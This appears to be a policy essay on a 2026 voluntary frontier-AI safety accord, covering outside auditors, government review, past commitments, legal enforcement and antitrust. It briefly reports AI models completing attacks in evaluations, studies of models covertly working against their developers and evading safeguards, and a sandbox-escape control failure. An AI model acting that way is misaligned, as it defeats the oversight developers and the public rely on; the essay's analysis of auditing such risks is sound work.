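This ranking reverses the one from OpenAI's own test with a planted target, in which Astra never attacked. Both results may well be correct, because the tests offered different temptations and a more skilled model may also complete attacks that a weaker one would attempt and abandon. Someone who saw only OpenAI's result would have concluded that the new model was safer in this respect, which is a strong reason to have an outsider design some of the tests.

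AISI's percentages also describe a model under particular instructions, so they can't predict how it will behave in ordinary use. AISI's other result for Astra was only 12%, and clearer instructions nearly eliminated the attacks. The 29.2% was also measured with the classifiers, one of the model's barriers, turned off. An auditor of the controls would want to know how many of those attacks the classifiers would have stopped.

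### Evaluators inside the company

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 could follow a training run as it happens, instead of receiving a finished model shortly before release. This matters most for research models that are never released.

By mid-November OpenAI had named four organisations for the first stage. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

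- Apollo Research will study whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developers, and whether existing safeguards would notice.
- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will analyse them during training. It will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

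Depending on the task, the auditors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, and talk to the engineers responsible. As described, this access is much deeper than was normal in January, and in some respects it resembles AAL-2 or higher.

OpenAI says the work supports its commitments under the Accord. The Accord allows this because it accepts an evaluator. But as ITPro describes them, none of the four tasks audits whether test environments stay closed, the control that failed in July, and none covers theft of model weights. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may add such work later.

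Formal access to employees is also of little use to an auditor if they are afraid to speak. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC report. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders can't settle it. Either way, an auditor who interviews engineers needs them to know what they may tell her. A company could give its staff a short written list of topics they may always discuss with an auditor, and promise in the contract not to punish them for doing so.

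### The government's 30 days

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, created a voluntary review of frontier models before release. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days, mainly so that officials can look for cybersecurity dangers and prepare for them. The National Security Agency measures what the models can do through a classified process.

The government has advantages as an evaluator. It knows things about foreign hackers that no private firm does, and it doesn't depend on the developer for business. It might discover that a model can break into a type of industrial controller and warn the controllers' operators before anyone else has the model.

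The review's results are hard for others to use. In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues (2026) note that officials can't openly share classified criteria, and that hospitals and utilities would have to act on findings they can't verify. A developer in a hurry can also skip the review. Raul Brens Jr., one of the contributors, doubts that 30 days is enough, because the government took about 60 to organise its response to Anthropic's Mythos. In August, officials met the largest developers to clear up confusion about the rules. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the administration is keeping the resulting framework private and that smaller AI companies are unhappy about this.

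The review is also narrower than the Accord's third layer. Shortly before release, officials learn what a model can do, but not whether the developer's monitors worked in a given month. They may never see a model that the company only uses internally.

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who publishes?

Desai objects that the Accord doesn't say who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter qualifications would probably help its business. Her objection is still sound, and it matches what lawyers who don't sell assurance have found in the text.

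Money is the most obvious problem. An auditor whose fee depended on a favourable result would be worthless, but such fees are easy to forbid. It is harder to deal with an auditor who hopes for next year's contract. Other professions limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. Such limits are awkward with so few frontier developers. A firm that audited all six signatories for equal fees and had no other income would get about 17% from each, so it would need other clients or a higher limit.

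Brundage and colleagues would rather end auditors' dependence on the audited company altogether, and at AAL-3 they require audit funding to come from elsewhere. For example, all six companies could pay into a common fund, and someone else could assign the auditors. Many people who understand frontier models also hold equity in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar these people from leading audits of companies they partly own, but would let them help if they disclose their interests.

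A company can get a good report without misleading anyone outright by asking for a review of only the controls it knows are in order. Desai adds that an assessor who helped to design a control shouldn't judge it. The company's own policy is also a weak standard to audit against. OpenAI proposed annual outside audits in its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, but Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that these would test whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether its public reports are complete or its redactions justified.

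It is better if the auditor chooses her own methods and can follow a problem beyond the agreed scope. If the company refuses her the logs, the refusal should affect her conclusion, not just appear in a footnote. Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence have to qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similarly adverse conclusions.

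Publication is simpler to arrange. A company can fairly ask to correct factual errors and withhold details that would help an attacker, but it shouldn't be able to rewrite the conclusion or delay the report until after a launch. The auditor can send the full text to the board committee and publish a shorter version herself, stating what she left out and whether she agreed with the cuts.

### Who could vouch for the auditors?

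Californian legislators proposed two answers in 2025. One, SB 813, would in its original form have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. This answers Desai's question about who qualifies, and gives companies a reason to take part. But bodies competing for developers' fees might be tempted to attract customers by being lenient, so the scheme would depend on an attorney general willing to withdraw approval.

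The more modest AB 1405 would require people who audit AI systems to enrol with a state agency, which would publish the list and take reports of misconduct. A customer could then find out whether anyone had complained about an auditor, but enrolment wouldn't show that the auditor can tell whether a sandbox is secure.

Professional standards could cover some of this sooner. A group of evaluators has written a first standard, AEF-1, under which assessors disclose their conflicts of interest, choose their own methods and accept no payment that depends on the result. But no one in the field inspects the assessors' work. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board that examines the work of American financial auditors and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar board for AI, whose standards the government would approve.

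Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in talks in September about creating their own organisation to test advanced models before release, according to CNN reporting cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. A shared body could compare companies using the same tests, which separately hired auditors may not do. But it would depend on the companies it judges unless outsiders controlled its budget and appointments.

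There may not be enough qualified people for any of these schemes. There are few specialist evaluation organisations, and they are small. The accounting firms that know how to test a control mostly have no experience of trying to break out of a sandbox. Desai and Brundage and colleagues favour mixed teams, in which an assurance firm examines the records and a technical group attacks the systems. One of them has to take responsibility for the whole audit, or each may assume that the other checked how the records relate to the systems.

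OpenAI's four evaluators are the most clearly identified so far. CNA's account of the December meeting gives the deadline for hiring auditors but does not name an auditor for any of the six companies. Once the auditors are named, their contracts will reveal more than their names. OpenAI has published excerpts from the agreements it uses for pre-release tests. If each signatory did the same for its new auditor, outsiders could see what the auditor may examine, who pays, and whether the auditor can publish findings the company dislikes.

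## Are voluntary commitments kept, and what could make them binding?

The best evidence on whether AI companies keep promises like the Accord comes from their commitments to the Biden administration. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed between July 2023 and July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for each indicator it met, judged by its own public documents up to the end of 2024.

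The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The 22.9% that Wang and colleagues also give for this average can't be right. With three indicators and 16 companies, there were 48 possible points. If 11 companies earned none and none earned all three, the other five had at most 10 points between them, or 21%.

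These scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and they have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. A company with excellent security would score zero if it disclosed none of it. Still, at least one company had published enough to earn each of the three points on weight security, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

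The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they don't make models that produce either. All 16 got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they all belonged to one consortium that a government agency had set up.

One of the low scores is a warning for the Accord, whose second layer uses the verb "empower" for the internal team. In 2023 the companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, but only Google and Inflection had published evidence that they had done so. Even OpenAI did not earn this point, which required a company to name such a team and give it adequate resources or the authority to address risks.

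A company with a perfect score might have done the same things without making the commitment, so we can't tell from scores alone whether commitments change what companies do. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that followed, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary practices already fitted the commitments better. They suggest that six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they did for each part and whether they would have done it anyway. On that schedule, reports on the Accord would come out at the end of March 2027.

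### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. By November 2025, eight of the 20 companies that had signed by then had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). That is a poor record for a promise that only required publishing a document. All six companies that later signed the Accord had published a framework.

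*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the 12 published frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. The paper used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a high standard, and nobody should expect a young industry to match decades of practice in nuclear power. However, a company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could have done far better without inventing anything. The gap was widest in governance, and seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

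| Accord signatory | 2023 promises with public evidence | Strength of safety framework, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% |

The left column covers whether a company could show that it had kept its promises, and the right column how much it promised. A company that promised little can do well in the left column and badly in the right.

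Rankings also depend on what the rater counts. Meta scores slightly above Google in SaferAI's ratings because its framework has more explicit commitments, but AI Lab Watch, which also assesses wider practice, gave Google's AI division 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also helped G42, a rated company from the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third.

The most common weakness was vague language. Companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate", which makes it hard to show that they broke a commitment. They often left unclear who had the final decision. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had weakened some commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

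xAI is the clearest case of a gap between promise and conduct. It released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. An earlier draft of the framework had set specific limits for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for cyber ability, and the final version, published in August, no longer had them. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the limits because of Grok 4, but with the limits gone, an outsider could no longer accuse the company of exceeding them.

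### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic scored highest in that rating because of a policy it has since rewritten. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

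There is a reasonable case for this change. If a careful company stops while less careful ones continue, the less careful ones will soon have the most capable models, and the pause may make nobody safer. A pledge to stop regardless of what competitors did might have forced Anthropic to do something it believed was harmful.

The obvious criticism is that the exception applies when competition is fiercest and developers are most tempted to cut corners. If every developer adopted it, two evenly matched companies could each cite the other to justify continuing with inadequate safeguards. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Outsiders also can't easily tell what counts as a "significant" lead.

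The exception is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. But the companies at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) also agreed that their approaches might evolve, provided they publicly explained the changes and the reasons for them. A signatory can therefore revise almost any part of its approach and still keep its promise to be open about changes.

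Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training after the incidents of 2026 without having promised to. A written pledge is still useful because an employee who thinks a pause is overdue can cite it before anything goes wrong.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

The most direct way to enforce a voluntary promise in the United States is through the FTC, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who used to work on AI policy at Google, explained how this applies to public commitments. A company that makes one is telling the world what it intends to do, so if it doesn't follow through, the FTC can argue that it misled people.

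Suppose a company advertises that an independent auditor has tested the controls on its agents, when the auditor has only read its policy documents, and a hospital buys the agents partly because of that claim. The FTC would have a fairly strong case, because the claim is specific, false and important to the buyer. The FTC would have a much weaker case against a company that called its controls "robust", because the company could always find some sense in which that was true.

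The wording of the Accord makes such a case harder. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the signatories introduced the four layers with the words "we believe each company should implement". The writer, who worked for CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should". A company that had done nothing could still claim to believe that it should implement the layers. The companies wrote "will" only when they promised to meet regularly to establish standards.

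The FTC might have a stronger case based on the companies' later statements. The White House statement of December uses firmer verbs, "agreed" and "committed", and the companies' own roadmaps could be even firmer. But a company's lawyers may anticipate this and cut every specific claim from its roadmap before publication.

Keeping such a promise also creates evidence. When the earlier commitments came out, Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* argued that the companies' security tests and public reports would leave extensive documents that the FTC could use. The FTC could also use an auditor's reports under the Accord, which it could demand even if the company never published them. This is a good reason for auditors to put their doubts in writing, but it also gives companies an incentive to prefer auditors who leave doubts out of their reports.

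Enforcement would probably be slow. A first deception case usually ends in an order, and large fines come only if the company breaks it, as happened to Facebook in 2019. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the administration's Super Intelligence Force, whose stated aim is to keep America ahead in AI, so he may be reluctant to sue the country's leading developers. State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer laws and don't answer to the president. Crowell & Moring reports that they are among the officials investigating AI companies more and more aggressively.

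### Investors, customers and victims

Securities law protects investors from false or misleading statements that matter to them. Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have listed shares, and Anthropic has filed for a listing. If one of them told shareholders that a board committee reviewed every audit of its models when the committee had never met, investors could sue and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could take action. A general statement about taking safety seriously would rarely be grounds for either.

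In 2025 an advisory committee recommended that the SEC require companies to disclose how their boards oversee the use of AI, according to Crowell & Moring. Such a rule would suit the Accord's fourth layer. But securities law exists to protect investors, and a danger to the public may never affect a company's share price, or may affect it only after people have been hurt.

Someone harmed by a model can also sue the developer for negligence. They have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. The Accord could help them even though it isn't binding, because courts often look at what an industry considers good practice. If a company had signed a statement saying each company should hire an outside auditor, it would have trouble persuading a jury that hiring one was unreasonable.

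If an AI agent broke into a company's servers, the company might well win such a case, since it could use the logs to prove what happened and put a figure on the repairs. The family of someone who died in a biological attack would find it much harder to prove which model had helped the attacker, or that the help had made any difference. The damages from a catastrophe could also exceed everything the developer owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer too little reason to prevent such harm.

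Customers can already seek binding commitments through their contracts. A bank buying an AI agent can ask for the four layers in its contract, with a right to see the auditor's conclusions and to cancel if the AI company dismisses the auditor. The promise would then be as enforceable as any other contract term, though only by that bank. A small business that clicks "accept" on standard terms doesn't have the bargaining power to get these terms.

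### Two histories of soft law

The government is the largest customer, and it can make a voluntary standard binding through its purchases, without a new statute. In *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu (2026) traces how this happened in cybersecurity.

In 2013 an executive order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a framework for managing cybersecurity risks. NIST published it in 2014 as voluntary guidance for companies that run critical infrastructure, and Congress kept it voluntary in a law later that year. Federal agencies already had officers responsible for security, and inspectors general audited the agencies annually. In 2016, officials rearranged the audit questions to follow the framework's five main functions, which gave agencies a reason to learn the framework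 before anyone ordered them to use it.

The 2017 order gave agencies 90 days to report how they were managing their risks and applying the framework, and an agency with a weak report risked losing part of its IT budget. The framework then spread to companies that sold to the government. Several states, including Ohio, Connecticut and Utah, later gave companies that followed such a standard a defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

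In 2012, the Obama administration published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which set out seven principles as the basis for voluntary codes of conduct. The president promised to work with Congress to put the principles into law, and in 2015 the administration drafted a bill that would have let the FTC enforce them. Industry objected that the bill would obstruct innovation, while consumer groups said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. No member of Congress agreed to sponsor it, so it was never introduced.

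Liu attributes the difference to what the government controlled. It could cut its own agencies' budgets, but it wasn't Facebook's customer and didn't pay for Google's computers. It is a major customer of AI companies, so it could use the method that worked for cybersecurity. Liu was writing about the June executive order on reviewing models before release, but the argument applies equally to the Accord.

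The comparison is only partly encouraging. NIST's framework was detailed enough for officials to turn it into audit questions, and the Accord won't be until the companies have written their standards. The framework succeeded mainly with agencies and contractors, and it is still voluntary for private infrastructure companies. Liu describes its adoption but gives no evidence on whether the agencies suffered fewer break-ins.

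A government contract also normally covers the product the government buys, so a clause about that product would not have covered the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. To cover a company's internal research, the government would have to make its purchases conditional on how the company runs its laboratory. That is a lot to demand from one of very few suppliers, though each supplier would have to worry that a competitor would accept the terms.

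### What binding rules add

Legislators have already written, or proposed, binding rules on several of the Accord's subjects.

| | Main duty for the largest developers | Outside check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Four layers of controls and audits | Auditor or evaluator whom the company chooses | Voluntary; first steps due by 31 December 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, including for models used internally | No compulsory audit | In force since January 2026 |
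| New York RAISE Act | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | No compulsory audit | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo safety audits | Audit | State law by October 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks | The EU's AI Office | In force; fines for these duties possible since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish a framework covering catastrophic risks, weight security and release decisions | Annual audit, plus licensed verifiers for the very largest | Bill in the House of Representatives, introduced in July 2026 |

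The New York date comes from the legal publisher Mondaq. WXXI News reports that developers in the state had to start registering in November. Crowell & Moring identifies Illinois as the state that requires safety audits. California has approached outside checks differently, with new laws this autumn on validating AI auditors.

Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than two hours. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which for the same company would be $150 million, or about 11 days of revenue. A company found to have broken the law also has to explain the finding to customers and investors, but a $1 million fine on its own would hardly delay a profitable launch.

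SB 53 lets courts enforce a company's voluntary framework, but the company still writes it, and the framework's wording matters more than the size of the fine. Stelling and colleagues observe that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promised to suspend training after any escape from a sandbox could break the law by continuing, while one that promised to "consider appropriate measures" could probably continue without legal risk. The law might therefore encourage companies to promise less. The EU's Code of Practice gives them less freedom because it sets criteria that a signatory's framework must meet.

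The proposed FRONTIER Act would address this problem by setting different requirements for different tiers of developers, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter amuse on X. Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their published framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the framework, if followed exactly, would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, including when the company uses a model only internally.

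The Accord doesn't require anyone to ask this question. The verifier could reject a framework that promised to review only one agent session in a thousand, even if the company kept that promise. The Department of Commerce would license verifiers, so a developer couldn't choose just anyone.

The newsletter's main objection is that there may be too few verifiers. If three firms hold licences and each appointment takes nine months, the shortage could block a developer as effectively as a ban. The bill's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, seem to have foreseen this, since the bill would have the Government Accountability Office examine the market for verifiers every year. Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks outside audits don't go far enough and wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. His plan wouldn't depend on a private market, but government reviews could also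 be delayed by a backlog.

The bill would also override some state laws. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law must do this because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. A similar provision helped turn consumer groups against the privacy bill in 2015. Whether the override makes people safer depends on which state rules it removes. Ending Illinois's audits before federal ones began, for example, would leave a gap in required audits.

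Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act in October. Bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so if this one doesn't pass by 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Should the companies police themselves?

According to The News' *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argues that new rules are less necessary than they seem because existing security laws would punish companies for neglect. Those laws also don't depend on a definition of "frontier model" that may be out of date in a year. Safety advocates reply that the laws apply only after the damage is done. The laws also do nothing about damage that nobody traces to a developer, and some of this year's incidents stayed hidden for months.

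Juan Londoño of Cato is more positive about the Accord itself. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he calls it in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard, but says it leaves questions about the governance of frontier AI unanswered. The strongest support for this view is probably the commercial incentive. Mehta thinks companies' biggest reason to keep their word is that they want people to use their products, and people are more comfortable using a product they trust. This incentive works for failures that customers can see, but customers rarely find out what happened in a training run. xAI's missing model card also suggests that some companies can break a public promise without much loss.

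Tom Wheeler's complaint that the companies set the scope of their own oversight reflects his more general view, stated in *The empty national AI policy framework* for the Brookings Institution, that "Power does not regulate itself." However, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that governments accept a proposal by AI companies for common standards, on condition that governments and civil society take part and that the results are enforceable. Google, Amazon and Meta donate to Brookings, which discloses this and states that donations don't influence its findings.

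This position shares with Cato's the view that the companies know most about their models and should help write the standards. The two positions differ on who else must agree to a standard and what happens to a company that ignores it.

Representative Ro Khanna of California welcomed the independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. An agency could then learn of a serious finding even if the board did nothing, as happened with Meta's privacy programme. It could also notice that two companies had the same weakness, which neither board would know.

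The arrangement would work only as well as the agency did. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials had long been suspicious of the groups best suited to this work because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. The Accord marks a change of attitude, but a future administration could still reject competent auditors for their politics or accept weak ones because they were friendly. Neither the agency nor the board committee could bury a finding alone if auditors reported to both.

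The public doesn't fully trust AI companies or the government to handle AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, three-quarters of Americans said AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage. Earlier in the year, the Pew Research Center found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

Ben Buchanan, who helped to write the 2023 voluntary pledges, says in Sanger (2026), *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, that the administration recognised at the time that they would not be enough and followed them with an executive order. Buchanan has consulted for Anthropic, which has called for regulation. Executive orders bind quickly but can be revoked just as quickly, and Trump revoked this one after taking office. A statute lasts longer, but House Speaker Mike Johnson has called for voluntary commitments instead, according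 to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), and a Speaker has great influence over which bills reach a vote.

### When rivals write the standards together

The companies' only firm promise in the Accord, to meet and establish standards, is the most likely to get them sued. American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Most technical standards are lawful because their benefits outweigh any harm to competition, but an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce is almost always illegal.

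If the six companies agree on a way to test whether a sandbox is closed, the agreement should be fairly safe legally, because each company can still build whatever it likes and release it whenever it likes. If they agree not to train any model above a certain size before next summer, their motive may be the same, but customers get fewer new products, and a court might treat the agreement like one among carmakers not to build faster cars. The lawsuits already filed over "pacing" allege this second kind of coordination.

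A good motive is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In the 1970s, a society of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety would have to explain why their case was different. The president's signature on the Accord wouldn't settle the matter, because officials generally can't exempt companies from antitrust law without authority from Congress.

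Standards can also hurt competitors who have no part in setting them. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with new voters to keep plastic pipes out of a widely used safety code. A plastic pipe maker sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies were not immune from antitrust law. If a rule required every frontier developer to have a monitor costing $50 million a year, all six signatories could afford it, but it would ruin a small laboratory, even one whose models were safer.

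The companies can reduce these risks by publishing draft standards, admitting smaller developers and independent experts, and keeping launch dates, prices and training plans out of the meetings. They can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a planned agreement before they adopt it. An agreement to limit the pace of development carries a risk that openness wouldn't remove, because rivals would still be agreeing to produce less. Companies that want such a limit would be much safer asking Congress to set it or to permit the agreement.
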